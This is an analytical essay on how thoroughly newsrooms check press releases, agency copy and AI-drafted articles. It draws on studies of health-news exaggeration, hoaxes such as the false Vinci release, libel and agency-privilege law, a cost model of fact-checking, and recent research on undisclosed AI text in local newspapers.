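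Journalists have a reason to say that they check things, and "check" can mean anything from confirming the spelling of a name to reading the underlying data. One of the seven sceptics tried to check factual claims in releases, but saw no way to check company-sponsored surveys and used them anyway. The share of stories that nobody checked must be lower than the share without visible corroboration, but we can't tell from these answers how much lower.

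Visible context can also be misleading. A *Guardian* article about the breast cancer drug Femara drew largely on a press release from its manufacturer, Novartis. The release already quoted researchers and cancer pressure groups, so an article based on it alone could look well sourced even though the company had chosen every source. The *Guardian*'s independent addition was a short comment from a cancer expert at University College London.

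Going back to the original evidence is a better sign of substantive review, and it was rare. In March 2006 the *British Medical Journal* issued a press release about a review that had found no clear evidence, across 89 studies, that the omega 3 fats in oily fish benefit health. Eight newspapers in Lewis and colleagues' case study covered it. Only Nigel Hawkes of *The Times* seems to have used the journal article itself, which supplied about half of his 665 words. The *Independent* ran nearly 1,000 words on its front page, about half of them new, but copied the British Heart Foundation's quotations word for word from a press release.

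### Hoaxes

Hoaxes test editors more directly, because the supplied text contains a known error. The bogus survey about Sydney's gullible residents is one example, and two others show different kinds of failure.

In 2015 the science journalist John Bohannon and two German television reporters ran a real but deliberately poor trial of chocolate as a diet aid. They had usable data from only 15 people, some of whom ate dark chocolate every day alongside a low-carbohydrate diet, and they took 18 different measurements over three weeks. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time. With 18 independent measurements, however, the probability of at least one such result by chance is:

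1 − 0.95^18 ≈ 60%

The chocolate group lost weight 10% faster than the group on the diet alone. A journal published the paper for a fee, and Bohannon wrote a press release. The German tabloid *Bild* put the story on its front page, and many other outlets followed. In his account for the website io9, Bohannon wrote that hardly any reporters asked how many people had taken part and that none of the coverage seemed to quote an outside researcher. Asking about the number of participants would have exposed the study's most obvious weakness.

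Catching the false release about the French construction company Vinci in November 2016 required no scientific knowledge. Someone impersonated the company and announced that it had dismissed its finance director and would have to restate its accounts. Bloomberg published the news within minutes, and Vinci's share price briefly fell by about 18%. The French financial markets regulator later fined Bloomberg. A call before publication to a press officer whose number the journalists already had would have been enough to catch it.

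These cases prove that false material can get through experienced newsrooms, but not how often it does. The catch rate is the share of errors in a draft that the reviewer finds. To calculate it, we need to know how many people reviewed the false text and how many of them noticed the problem, but with hoaxes we usually know only who published it.

Suppose a hoaxer sends a release to 1,000 journalists and ten publish it. If the other 990 deleted it unread, all ten people who reviewed it missed the error, so the catch rate is zero. If 490 of the 990 read it and recognised it as nonsense, and the rest deleted it unread, 490 of 500 reviewers caught it, so the rate is 98%. The same ten articles would be published in both cases. Hoaxers also have more reason to publicise a success than a failure, and they design their material to get past editors, unlike a press officer who makes an ordinary mistake.

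### Exaggerated health research

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by collecting every press release from a group of organisations, whether or not it led to a published story. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press*, did this with 462 health-related releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011. They compared each release with the scientific paper it described and with any resulting news stories, 668 in total.

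The researchers looked for three kinds of exaggeration. The first was advice to readers that was more direct or explicit than anything in the paper. The second was a stronger causal claim than the paper made, in research that had found only a correlation. For example, a paper might report that wine drinkers have higher rates of cancer, while the news story says wine increases the risk of cancer. The third was a conclusion about humans that went beyond the paper, when the research was on animals, cells or simulations.

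Between 33% and 40% of the releases contained exaggeration, depending on the kind. *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019) repeated the comparison with 348 releases that the same universities issued in 2014 and 2015. The table shows the share of news stories in each study that contained exaggeration when the release had exaggerated in the same way and when it had not.

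| Kind of exaggeration | 2011, exaggerated release | 2011, other release | 2014–15, exaggerated release | 2014–15, other release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 58% | 17% | 49% | 60% |
| Cause from correlation | 81% | 18% | 82% | 16% |
| Humans from non-human research | 86% | 10% | 72% | 9% |

The result for causal claims was almost the same both times. The odds that a news story would exaggerate a causal claim were about 20 times higher if the press release had done so. In the 2011 data, 81% of stories exaggerated when the release did (odds of 0.81/0.19, or about 4.3), compared with 18% when it did not (odds of 0.18/0.82, or about 0.2).

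The second study did not replicate the result for advice. Bratton and colleagues suspect their definition was the problem. Under it, a journalist who reports a possible benefit of chocolate and sensibly adds that readers should not eat too much would count as exaggerating if the paper contained no such warning. The other two measures are more reliable evidence of what happens in newsrooms.

The table also gives a rough idea of how much the newsrooms corrected. In 2011, 19% of the stories about releases with an exaggerated causal claim did not repeat the exaggeration. For exaggerated claims about humans, the figure was 14%. Some of these journalists had presumably checked the paper or asked a scientist. Others may have cut the claim for space or used more cautious words out of habit, so checking probably explains only some of these corrections. The figures for other releases show that newsrooms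 also introduced exaggerations of their own.

Editors could also have protected readers by rejecting the exaggerated releases. Hoaxes don't measure how often this happens, but Sumner and colleagues could, and they found no sign of it. Of the releases with exaggerated causal claims, 57% led to at least one news story, compared with 50% of the others, and the difference was not statistically significant. In a Dutch study that Bratton and colleagues cite, the exaggerated releases were more likely to get coverage.

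None of this proves that the releases caused the exaggeration in the news. Some papers may be easy to overstate, so press officers and journalists could have exaggerated them in the same way independently. The researchers also used the scientific paper as their baseline, and papers contain exaggeration too, so an article could match its paper and still mislead readers. But journalists use press releases as a main source of science news, so much of the overstatement probably passed directly from release to article. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) found broadly similar results for releases from scientific journals, so the link is not limited to university press offices.

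### A trial that changed the releases

To test the causal link, Adams, Challenger and colleagues altered real press releases before journalists received them (*Claims of causality in health news*, 2019). Nine British press offices sent in drafts, and the researchers randomly assigned 312 to four groups. In one group, they suggested wording that matched the evidence, such as "may increase cancer risk" for a correlation and "increases cancer risk" for an experiment. In another, they inserted a sentence about whether the study could show cause and effect. The third group received both changes, and in the control group the researchers only replaced an unimportant word with a synonym. The press offices could reject any suggestion.

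The researchers then examined 2,257 news stories, without knowing which group each release belonged to. They first compared the groups as originally assigned, which preserves the benefits of randomisation:

| News content | With the relevant suggestion | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Headline matches the evidence | 56% | 52% |
| Main claim matches the evidence | 62% | 60% |
| Statement about cause and effect | 15% | 10% |

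Only the difference in headlines was statistically significant, and it came from the group that received both changes. Headlines in the group with new wording alone did no better than those in the control group.

We can learn little about journalists from this weak result, because the releases hardly differed and most newsrooms never saw a change they could respond to. Press offices had already become more cautious by the time the trial began, and they turned down many of the suggestions. The main claim matched the evidence in 91% of the releases with suggested wording and in 82% of those without it.

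Adams and colleagues therefore also compared the news according to what the final releases contained. The differences were much larger, but this comparison loses the benefit of randomisation, since a press office that accepts a caveat may differ in other ways from one that refuses it. In stories about observational studies, where cautious wording was appropriate, the main claim was cautious 64% of the time if the release was cautious and 34% if it was not. So when the release was not cautious, about a third of the stories were more careful than the release. That is a better rate than the 19% from 2011, though the two studies defined overstatement differently. Of the stories about cautious releases, 36% made a stronger claim than the evidence allowed.

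When a press release contained an explicit statement about cause and effect, journalists kept one in only 20% of their news stories. When the release had none, they added one in fewer than 1%. Most of these statements were caveats that the study could not show that one thing had caused another.

Press offices may have feared that caution would reduce their coverage, but the trial found little evidence of this. In both groups, with and without suggested wording, 55% of releases made the news. Releases that contained a statement about cause and effect received more coverage than those without one.

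Most of the improvement in this field seems to have come from the people who write the releases, who made their corrections before an editor saw the text. In releases about observational research, explicit caveats rose from under 10% in 2014–15 to over 30% in the drafts that press offices submitted to the trial, before anyone had suggested a change. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020), in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, also found that overstated causal claims became less common in releases after the 2014 research.

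### Stories with an opponent

News desks add opposing sources to some stories. The *Mail*'s article on salt and the *Today* debate about impatient young people both included a competent critic of the supplier's claim. *The World at One* gave the tax credits story more than 12 minutes and interviewed a claimant, a member of the Institute for Fiscal Studies and three politicians. It added more information than any other outlet in Lewis and colleagues' sample. ITV's evening news covered the same story in 15 seconds with hardly any detail.

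Opposing views can also arrive as supplied copy. In April 2006 the *Independent* published a detailed analysis of international trade negotiations that drew almost entirely on releases from Oxfam, a parliamentary committee and the World Development Movement, together with a government statement. The journalist did useful work in selecting and combining them, and readers could compare several positions. This kind of balance takes few newsroom resources, but it depends on an organised opponent with its own press office. There are several in trade policy, but there might be none for the invented council report about the swimming pool, in which case nobody would send the editor a release pointing out that the €400,000 was spread over four years.

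Opponents also tend to dispute policies and interpretations rather than details. The Press Association's story on tax credits drew on several critics but still put one figure in the wrong year. It also apparently changed the tax authority's "around six million" families to five million. The reporter had the correct figures in the documents that supplied the rest of the story.

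## Why the check is often light

The Press Association reporter who put the tax credits total in the wrong year could have caught the mistake in about a minute by looking at the committee's release again. Journalists skip such checks because they are short of time and trust the supplier, and their employers have limited reason to object because most errors do them little harm. Direct evidence supports the first two causes, but the third rests more on reasoning.

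### More pages for a similar number of staff

Lewis and colleagues measured the size of six British national newspapers over two decades, counting a tabloid page as half a broadsheet page. Leaving out advertising, the average issue grew from 14.6 pages in 1985 to 26.4 in 1995 and 41 in 2006. National newspaper companies did not add staff to match, averaging 786 editorial employees in 1985, around 500 for most of the 1990s and 741 in 2004. The 1980s figures are patchy, but later figures from the publisher of the *Sun* and the *News of the World* show the same pattern. Its editorial staff rose from 417 in 1995 to 485 in 2004, while the *Sun*'s editorial pages more than doubled.

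The researchers concluded that the average journalist had to produce three times as much as twenty years earlier. That probably overstates the pressure on news reporters, because many of the extra pages were in supplements and computers had made writing faster. But some of the staff in the later figures worked on websites, and the page counts leave out their work there.

Journalists' own accounts support this. Of the 42 whom Lewis and colleagues consulted, 30 thought journalists were writing more stories than a decade earlier, and two-thirds thought they were checking their source material less. Only one thought checks had increased, because of the internet. The journalists wrote 4.5 stories a day on average, with those at agencies writing about twice as many as those at newspapers. The Press Association's industry correspondent said he wrote about ten a day, up from no more than three when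 he joined 25 years earlier. He rarely spent more than an hour on a story.

Ten stories in an eight-hour day leave 48 minutes for each, including reading, phone calls and writing. Ten twenty-minute checks, like the one in the invented swimming pool story, would take three hours and twenty minutes of the correspondent's day.

Schafraad found a link between later publication and added content, which also suggests that time matters. However, a story still in the news after several days is probably a bigger story, which would also attract more reporting.

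These workload figures end in 2006. They help explain the copying that the Cardiff researchers found in that year's newspapers, but they don't measure how much time an editor has for a check in 2026.

Journalists were short of time partly because of the owners' decisions. Pre-tax profits at the national newspaper companies averaged nearly 8% of turnover between 1985 and 2004, although some titles lost money for years. Lewis, Williams and Franklin (2008) argue in *Four rumours and an explanation* that as circulation and revenue fell, publishers kept up their profits by having a fairly stable number of journalists fill a growing amount of space. Some publishers also cut staff. Express Newspapers reduced its editorial staff from 968 to 532 between 1996 and 2004, and a senior journalist told the researchers that the company seemed to be "living off the remnants of its brand".

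A shortage of time can keep a competent reporter from going back to the evidence. Nigel Hawkes, the health editor of *The Times*, went back to the original journal article for a story on fish oils. A month later, he took a story about a league table of heart surgeons almost entirely from the Healthcare Commission's press release, adding only minor facts about gaps in the data. He told the researchers that journalists recycled nearly everything from other sources and could not write so many stories otherwise.

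### Trust in the supplier

Lewis and colleagues found that journalists considered it much more acceptable to use agency copy than press releases, a difference that time pressure cannot explain. One national news correspondent complained that the news desk did not expect checks on agency stories and kept telling reporters to "take it off the wires and knock it into shape". A broadcast journalist described London desks demanding stories straight from the agencies "with few or no checks". Others said that information from a trusted source might not need checking.

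Newspaper reporters' trust in agencies is reasonable only if agencies reliably check what they receive. Three-quarters of the few agency journalists in the survey said they often used public relations material, while most newspaper and broadcast journalists said they used it only sometimes. The Press Association's industry correspondent admitted that he did not always have time to research companies' surveys and reports as thoroughly as he should. Newspaper reporters who trust an agency are therefore relying on journalists who have heavier workloads and more press releases to deal with than they do.

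### Legal protection for relying on an agency

Courts in some countries have accepted this trust as a defence. A newspaper that repeats a libel, a false published statement that damages someone's reputation, is normally liable as if it had made the statement itself, but American courts created an exception for agency stories, known as the wire service defence.

The leading case began in 1930, when *The Tampa Morning Tribune* in Florida printed two agency dispatches about a congressman charged with possessing whiskey during Prohibition. The second wrongly named John Layne, described as the congressman's secretary, as a co-defendant. Layne sued the newspaper for $15,000 and lost. In *Layne v. Tribune Co*, Chief Justice Davis (1933) wrote that a newspaper does not commit libel merely by reprinting an apparently authentic dispatch from a recognised and reliable agency. The claimant would have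 to show that the publisher had been careless or reckless, or prove specific damage. Davis reasoned that no newspaper could guarantee every item of its news, or verify every agency report in advance, and still publish promptly.

Many American states now recognise the defence. According to the Digital Media Law Project's *Wire Service Defense*, it generally applies if:

- the story came from a reputable news agency;
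- the publisher did not know that it was false;
- nothing in the story itself gave reason to doubt it;
- the publisher did not substantially change it.

The *Detroit Free Press* met these conditions when it published an agency story in which a man named Steve Howe blamed his family's financial problems on his father's drinking. The father sued. The court found that the newspaper had reproduced the story without substantial change and found no evidence that it knew of any falsehood, according to *Newspaper escapes liability over wire service story* by the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press.

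The condition about changes makes sense, because an agency should not answer for something a newspaper added. But it also gives editors a reason to leave the text alone, since an editor who rewrites an agency story without checking it may lose a defence that might have survived pasting the story in unread. Checking the story and correcting any errors would be safest for readers, but the defence does not require that unless something looks wrong.

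*Everything Old Is New Again, Part MDCCCXI* (2025), an article on the American legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, describes an older case, an 1811 libel trial in Pennsylvania. The judge suggested excusing a newspaper that innocently reprinted a libel if it had named its source, so that the injured person could sue whoever was responsible. He also saw that someone might abuse the rule by planting a story in an obscure, distant newspaper and then reprinting it where the victim lived. Press offices today can gain a similar advantage when an agency picks up their releases, though usually without malice.

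German law has a comparable exception, the agency privilege (*Agenturprivileg*). Press laws in most German states require the press to check the content, origin and truth of news before publication, with the care the circumstances demand. Hoene explains in *Publizistische Sorgfalt*, a chapter of a German press law handbook, that editors may normally rely on a recognised news agency's reports without checking their truth themselves. The courts give much the same reason as Davis did, that the media could not keep the public informed daily if they had to research every report again.

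The privilege ends as soon as the editors have concrete grounds for doubting the report. It covers only the truth of the report, so they must still decide whether they may lawfully name the people in it. It does not cover pictures from photo agencies or, as a rule, stories that other media have already published. German law is stricter here than the American defence, which courts have also applied to stories reprinted from other newspapers.

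Some press releases qualify, because German courts extend similar trust to official statements from public authorities, including the police, prosecutors and courts. A German newspaper could therefore probably print a council's announcement about its swimming pool without checking the savings. Hoene does not give language models the same status. Editors may use them for research, but they have to fact-check the results, and whoever publishes a model's errors is liable for them.

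German courts have held news agencies themselves to the full duty of care. In *Constitutional Court Discusses News Agencies' Duty of Care*, Scheuer (2003) describes a case in which an image consultant told a news agency that the German chancellor dyed his hair. The agency published the remark without trying to substantiate it, and lost in court. The courts rejected its argument that news agencies did not have to meet such high standards, partly because some media pass on agency reports without editing them. Under the German rules, then, newspapers can rely on the agency's check, and the agency must carry one out.

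### Bloomberg and the false Vinci release

The false press release about the construction company Vinci shows what can happen when a news agency does not check a release. Bloomberg is a news agency as well as a publisher, and traders follow its reports on their terminals. *Freedom of the press and the protection of financial markets* (2024), the final ruling from the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for civil and commercial cases, describes the case in detail.

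Bloomberg's "speed desk" in Paris, which published financial information from press releases and other sources in real time, received the release by email at 16:05 on 22 November 2016. It sent out its first dispatch 64 seconds later. Reading all 590 words in that time would have meant reading more than 550 words a minute, with no time left to write the dispatch. The journalists had not tried to read it all. They told investigators that they had looked at the date and place, and had judged from the release's general appearance that it came from a company they knew. They had not seen the sender's email address.

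There were plenty of warning signs. The language was unusually sensational and contained English legal expressions, although Vinci sent Bloomberg its releases only in French. The release mentioned rumours of insolvency proceedings, which were very unlikely given the company's finances. It gave a web domain that was not Vinci's, and the release did not appear on Vinci's real website. Vinci had also been the target of another false release two years earlier.

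A former press contact for Vinci alerted the journalists, who began deleting and correcting the dispatches about eight minutes after the first one. Other media had already repeated the news, according to the AMF, the French financial markets regulator. Investors who sold shares because of the dispatches lost €6.5 million.

In December 2019 the AMF fined Bloomberg €5 million under the European Union's rules on market abuse. These prohibit spreading false information that affects share prices if the person knew, or should have known, that it was false. Bloomberg argued that the rules allowed journalists to be punished only if they had profited from the information or had meant to mislead the market. The French courts rejected this argument and held that journalists acting in good faith are safe from punishment if they followed the rules of the profession, but not necessarily if they ignored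 them. The professional codes the courts cited put verification before speed.

They also cited Bloomberg's own rules. Under its guide, journalists had to first make sure that a press release was authentic, and to check any surprising detail. Bloomberg also had a procedure with examples of earlier hoaxes, and software that flagged unknown or unreliable email addresses. These rules were good, but its journalists did not apply them during the 64 seconds that mattered.

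Bloomberg described its journalists as victims of "a sophisticated hoax" (Bloomberg News, *Bloomberg Fined $3.5 Million in French Appeal Over Hoax Release*, 2021), and several journalists' organisations later supported its final appeal. They had reason to worry that large fines for honest mistakes could discourage reporting. In this case, though, a look at Vinci's website would have raised serious doubts. In September 2021 the Paris appeal court reduced the fine to €3 million because Bloomberg had corrected its error quickly. The Cour de cassation dismissed the final appeal on 14 February 2024.

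The ruling concerned market abuse, so it does not mean that a newspaper risks millions of euros whenever it prints a false press release. The court said the law may restrict the press more tightly when it reports financial information to investors. Bloomberg also had a large audience that could act on its dispatches within seconds. Ordinary news stories seldom cause losses that anyone can calculate so precisely.

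### What a check costs and what an error costs

An outlet pays for a check immediately, in working time and sometimes in lost speed. It pays for an error only if someone notices the error and makes trouble about it. If the check would find the error, it saves the outlet money when:

cost of the check < chance of an error × chance of exposure × loss if exposed

Suppose that an editor costs €30 an hour, so that a twenty-minute check costs €10. The other figures below are also invented.

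| Story | Chance of an error | Chance of exposure | Loss if exposed | Expected loss without a check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings from closing a pool | 5% | 10% | €500 | €2.50 |
| Fraud allegation against a named councillor, from the outlet's own reporter | 5% | 50% | €50,000 | €1,250 |
| The same allegation, from an agency | 1% | 50% | €1,000 | €5 |

Checking the pool story would cost the outlet €10 and avoid an expected loss of €2.50. The fraud allegation from its own reporter is well worth checking, because the councillor is likely to object and might win damages. If the allegation comes from an agency, an error is less likely and the legal protection reduces the possible loss, so checking would cost more than the loss it is expected to prevent.

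Readers may lose much more than the outlet. If a false savings figure would do €1,000 worth of harm to the public debate about the pool, the expected harm is 5% of that, or €50. The chance of exposure doesn't affect this figure, because an error can mislead readers even if nobody discovers it. Skipping the check would gain the outlet €7.50 on average, while the expected harm to readers would be €50.

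No study in this field has measured all these quantities, so the model is only a way of thinking about the problem. It does fit what journalists told Lewis and colleagues, that a controversial story might need a huge number of checks, including legal advice. It also fits Schafraad's finding that journalists did more work on controversial releases and less on good news, which is unlikely to draw complaints.

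The law offers readers little help with harmless-looking errors. In German civil law, only people whose own rights are affected can sue the media, according to the Universität Greifswald lecture notes *Allgemeine privat- und medienrechtliche Anforderungen* (2026), so nobody can sue over a badly researched report that harms only the general public. People who could sue may decide against it, because a trial is risky and would give the false statement more publicity. The media can therefore often hope to avoid liability even when they have broken the law.

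Errors in supplied copy may also damage an outlet's reputation less than its own mistakes do. If every newspaper prints the agency's wrong figure, none looks worse than the others, and each can blame the agency. But a newspaper that delays the story to check the figure will publish after its rivals, even if the figure turns out to be right.

For a speed desk like Bloomberg's, this delay is the main drawback of checking. Under German law, wanting to publish first does not excuse failing to check, and the French fine makes skipping the check more expensive. If one in 100,000 corporate releases were a convincing fake and each fake led to a €3 million fine, the expected loss would be €30 per release. Spending two minutes on the company's website would easily cost less than that, but losing business to a faster competitor might cost more.

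The model leaves out professional pride. Many journalists check things because they want to be right, whatever the financial return. One journalist in the Cardiff survey insisted on at least two check calls for every story, one to each side, but said that lack of time was making this harder.

### When relying on a supplier works, and when it fails

Relying on a competent agency can be a sensible division of labour. If 50 newspapers each spent twenty minutes checking the same agency story, they would use nearly 17 hours, mostly on the same phone calls. The agency could spend two extra hours on the story instead, and every newspaper would benefit. Newspapers could use the time saved for work that no agency has done, such as the *Guardian*'s long report in April 2006 on a scheme that gave the relatives of murder victims a say in court. Michael White, an assistant editor at the *Guardian*, called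 agency copy good raw material "in appropriate circumstances" and said it saved typing.

Relying on other stages to catch errors works only if at least one stage does the check. Suppose that 1,000 errors pass through a press office, an agency and a newspaper. If each finds 80% of the errors that reach it, only eight get into print (1,000 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If the agency still finds 80% but the other two rely on it and find only 10% each, 162 get through. If all three rely on one another and find 10% each, 729 do. The figure of eight is too optimistic, since errors that one person misses are often hard for the next to spot, but the difference between 162 and 729 shows how much depends on the agency.

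The second and third situations can look the same from inside a newsroom. In both, an editor receives a tidy story from a reputable supplier and sees no obvious reason to doubt it. To tell them apart, the editor would have to know what the agency had checked, and ordinary news copy seldom includes that information.

Agencies and newspapers can also both claim that they only pass the news on. In the Layne case, Davis compared a newspaper printing agency stories to a "screen" that reflects what others have written. In Germany, the Constitutional Court rejected the view that agencies merely transport reports and therefore owe less care. If judges in the same country accepted both arguments, neither the agency nor the newspaper would have a clear duty to check.

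The Press Association's industry correspondent told Lewis and colleagues that every day he received material he considered ridiculous. He wrote it up anyway, then saw national newspapers use it as the main story on a page, or even on the front page.

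## How much checking published AI text has had

The Cardiff researchers could compare a newspaper's article with the press release it drew on. People who study AI text usually have only the published article, because the draft stayed in a private chatbot conversation. They rely mostly on software that estimates which articles a language model wrote, and on newsrooms' accounts of their routines. In a few cases, the drafts have become available.

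### AI text in American newspapers

*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) examined 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online between mid-June and mid-September 2025. It used Pangram, a commercial detector that estimates from the wording whether a language model produced a text. Pangram labelled 5.2% of the articles AI-generated and 3.9% mixed, meaning that only some passages looked human. Together, 9.1% of the articles seemed to contain AI text.

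The share was 1.7% at newspapers with a print circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones. Most small papers used little AI, though. Their average was 8.5% per newspaper but their median was under 3%, so a minority of heavy users accounts for much of the difference. The share was highest for weather reports, at about 28%, and around 5% for crime and war reports. Newsrooms seem to use AI least where a mistake would cause them the most trouble, which is also where checking is most likely to be worth the effort.

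Russell and colleagues checked 200 articles that the detector had flagged, each from a different newspaper, and found that only seven disclosed the use of AI. They found no public AI policy at 186 of the newspapers. Two others banned AI-written content, so either somebody there had broken the rules without an editor noticing or the detector was wrong. In the version published in July 2026, they report a smaller audit in which five of 100 flagged articles disclosed AI use. A missing disclosure doesn't mean that nobody reviewed the article, since under the European exemption a careful review would allow a publisher to leave the label off.

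All these figures depend on a detector sold by Pangram Labs, which employs some of the researchers. The researchers state that the detector's output does not prove who wrote any particular article. False alarms seem rare overall. Pangram flagged five (0.1%) of 5,029 opinion articles published before ChatGPT's release. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 190 of the 186,507 newspaper articles, compared with the roughly 17,000 it did flag.

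GPTZero, a competing detector, agreed with Pangram on 490 of 500 articles that Pangram had labelled human, but on only 392 of 500 that it had labelled AI-generated. Russell and colleagues attributed the disagreements to differences in how the detectors treat mixed text. They may be right, but an editor accused of publishing AI text would have reason to ask for a second check if the only evidence came from one detector.

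Researchers with no stake in Pangram have found the same trend. *Echoes of Automation* (Ansari, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) ran three other detectors on over 40,000 news and opinion articles from 2020 to 2024, and counted an article as AI-generated only if at least two agreed. The share of AI-generated opinion articles at local outlets was about ten times higher after ChatGPT's release than before it, while the share at major outlets changed much less. This supports the finding that AI text is concentrated in smaller newsrooms, but it can't confirm the 9.1% figure.

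Some of the flagged text was probably supplied to newspapers by outside sources. Russell and colleagues looked for articles in their collection that closely resembled one another, often because several newspapers had run the same Associated Press story. Pangram labelled 3.1% of the near-identical articles AI-generated, but 14.3% of those that were similar but not identical. One likely explanation is that some newsrooms use AI to reword stories from elsewhere. AI text can also enter an article that a journalist wrote without AI. In one such *Calexico Chronicle* article, Pangram flagged a long quotation about a grant for planting trees at schools. Russell and colleagues thought someone had probably sent the quotation to the reporter.

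### Errors in the published articles

Russell and colleagues also fact-checked by hand 100 articles that Pangram had labelled AI-generated and 100 that it had labelled human-written. They found at least one hallucinated claim (a fluent statement that is false or has no basis in the source material) in 41% of the articles labelled AI-generated and 5% of those labelled human-written.

Four of their examples show what editors had let through:

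| Newspaper | What the article said | What Russell and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|
| *LA Sentinel* | 52% of adult women in the United States are on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme | The figure is 19% |
| *Santa Fe Reporter* | A government programme will expire in June 2030 | It will expire in 2027 |
| *Suncoast News* | Several direct quotations from a Board of Commissioners meeting | Most are not in the transcript, or differ from what people said |
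| *Advocate-Messenger* | The newspaper appears in print five days a week | It appears twice a week |

An editor could have corrected the first two errors in a few minutes with a search engine, and the third by spending longer with the transcript. Anyone who worked at the *Advocate-Messenger* should have spotted the fourth without looking anything up. The *Sentinel* article also called Donald Trump the "former President" in 2025, when he was in office. If an editor read these two articles before publication, they probably checked only for surface errors such as spelling mistakes.

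With samples of 100, the true rates could plausibly be 32% to 51% for the AI-labelled articles and 2% to 11% for the others. The gap is too wide to be chance, but AI may not explain all of it. AI-labelled articles come disproportionately from small newspapers, which have fewer people to check anything and might publish more errors even without AI. The 41% applies only to articles labelled AI-generated, not to the mixed ones, where a journalist may have written most of the text. The models behind these articles date from the summer of 2025 or earlier.

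Nobody outside the newsrooms knows what happened to each article before publication, and this is the main gap in the data on review. Suppose 41 of 100 published AI articles contain an error. The editors may have read 41 flawed drafts and corrected none, read 80 and corrected 39, or published the drafts unread. The published articles would look the same in all three cases, though the catch rate is zero in the first and about half in the second. We can say that whatever review took place was not enough, but not whether the editors missed the errors or never looked for them.

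The project behind the study is continuing. AI News Audit (2026) added articles up to 12 June 2026 and re-scored the whole collection with a newer version of Pangram.

### Drafts recovered from chatbot logs

An earlier study had the drafts that Russell and colleagues lacked. For *Developing Story* (2024), Brigham, Gao and colleagues searched WildChat, a public collection of 650,000 chatbot conversations. Its users had received free access to the language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting researchers publish their chats. They included journalists at two local news outlets, one in southern California and one covering a small Mediterranean country. Brigham and colleagues matched the chatbot's output to 111 articles on the outlets' websites.

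The journalists mostly pasted text into the chatbot and asked it for an article. Of the 182 pieces of source material, 34 were press releases and 33 were articles from other news organisations. Both counts are minimums, because the researchers counted only material they could find word for word online. The rest included interviews, official reports and event listings. One user asked the chatbot to write a new article from a competitor's story and to "not make it obvious" where the information came from. Another pasted in an entire WhatsApp conversation with a source, including the source's phone number and details of their children's health.

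Brigham and colleagues measured how much the journalists had edited the drafts by calculating ROUGE-L recall, the share of a draft's words that survive in the same order in the published article. The median was 0.62. At the Californian outlet, 48 of 79 articles appeared the day after the conversation, and at the other outlet, 19 of 32 appeared the same day.

Brigham and colleagues describe this as limited editing. Still, the median overlap of 0.62 leaves room for real changes, since more than a third of a typical draft's words had disappeared or moved. As with press releases, the overlap doesn't show whether anyone checked the facts. The speed doesn't show this either, because a day is plenty of time for a twenty-minute check, whether or not anyone did one.

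The researchers' search method probably raised the overlap. They searched the outlets' websites for text highly similar to the chatbot's output, so they would have missed drafts that editors had thoroughly rewritten or rejected. The sample was also very small, with only two outlets, and both were using models that are now several generations old. Current models make fewer obvious mistakes, which could make editing either less necessary or more careless. The study shows that some newsrooms have put press releases through a chatbot and published much of the result within a day, but it can't show how many do.

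### Newsquest's AI-assisted reporters

Some publishers now do this openly and on a large scale. Newsquest, a British company that owns local newspapers across the country, has built a tool called Copy Creator, which drafts a story from a press release or other material that a journalist pastes in. The company employs "AI-assisted reporters", whose job is to turn press releases into stories with the tool and to check the facts and quotations in the output. Maher's *Newsquest now employing 36 'AI-assisted reporters'* reports that the company had seven of these reporters at the end of 2023 and later 36.

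An awards entry published by AOP, a trade association for online publishers, puts the output at 9,000 stories a month from a team of more than 30 (AOP's *The AI-Assisted Reporter*). If 30 people each work 21 days a month, that comes to:

9,000 stories / (30 people × 21 days) ≈ 14 stories per person per day

In a 7.5-hour working day, each story would get about 31 minutes. With 36 people, that would rise to nearly 38 minutes, but Maher reports that they spend half a day each week on training, which reduces it to 34.

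These figures are an upper limit on checking time, because the same half hour has to cover choosing the release, running the tool, reading and editing the draft, and adding a headline and picture. The Press Association correspondent who wrote ten stories a day in 2006 had 48 minutes for each, but he also had to write them. If Copy Creator saves most of the writing time, an AI-assisted reporter could check a story at least as well as he did. But a twenty-minute check of every story would take about two-thirds of the available time, so most stories probably don't get one. Many may not need one, since a story about a charity bake sale, for example, usually has only a date, a place and a sum of money to check.

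Reporters can quickly find errors the tool has introduced by comparing its draft with the press release. To find out whether the release itself is true, they have to consult another source. In the invented swimming pool story, the draft would pass the first check if the council's own release contained the misleading €400,000. Newsquest's description suggests that somebody is meant to do both checks, since AOP describes the notes as information "verified by human editors". LocaliQ, Newsquest's marketing business, also claims that editors and journalists verify every story. Neither describes what the verification involves or how often it leads to a correction, and both have an interest in presenting the scheme well.

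Newsquest's main argument for the scheme is that it frees other reporters from rewriting releases. The company's chief executive told Press Gazette that when vandals cut down the Sycamore Gap tree in Northumberland in 2023, the AI-assisted reporter at the *Hexham Courant* filled much of that week's paper while a colleague investigated. This is a real benefit, and it answers one of the complaints journalists made to Lewis and colleagues. But the supplied copy still gets published, and the people who handle it do so full time, at about 14 stories a day.

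The New Zealand business site BusinessDesk uses AI to write full articles from stock exchange announcements, according to *AI-assisted news common in NZ*, published by Auckland University of Technology.

### The rewrite desk in Cleveland

Cleveland.com and the *Plain Dealer*, which share a newsroom in Ohio, use AI to write up their own reporting. *In This Cleveland Newsroom, AI Is Writing (But Not Reporting) the News* (*Columbia Journalism Review*, 2026) describes a desk that started work in January 2026. Reporters send in their notes, and a specialist has a chatbot turn them into an article. The specialist and the reporter then both check the article, especially the quotations, which they have found the AI is most likely to get wrong.

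Leila Atassi, the editor who supervises the desk, said the AI makes errors but none had reached publication. She also said reporters produced as many stories per week as before and had an extra day for reporting. One of them, Hannah Drown, used the time to sit at farmers' kitchen tables and hear what they thought of a plan to attract large-scale industry to their county.

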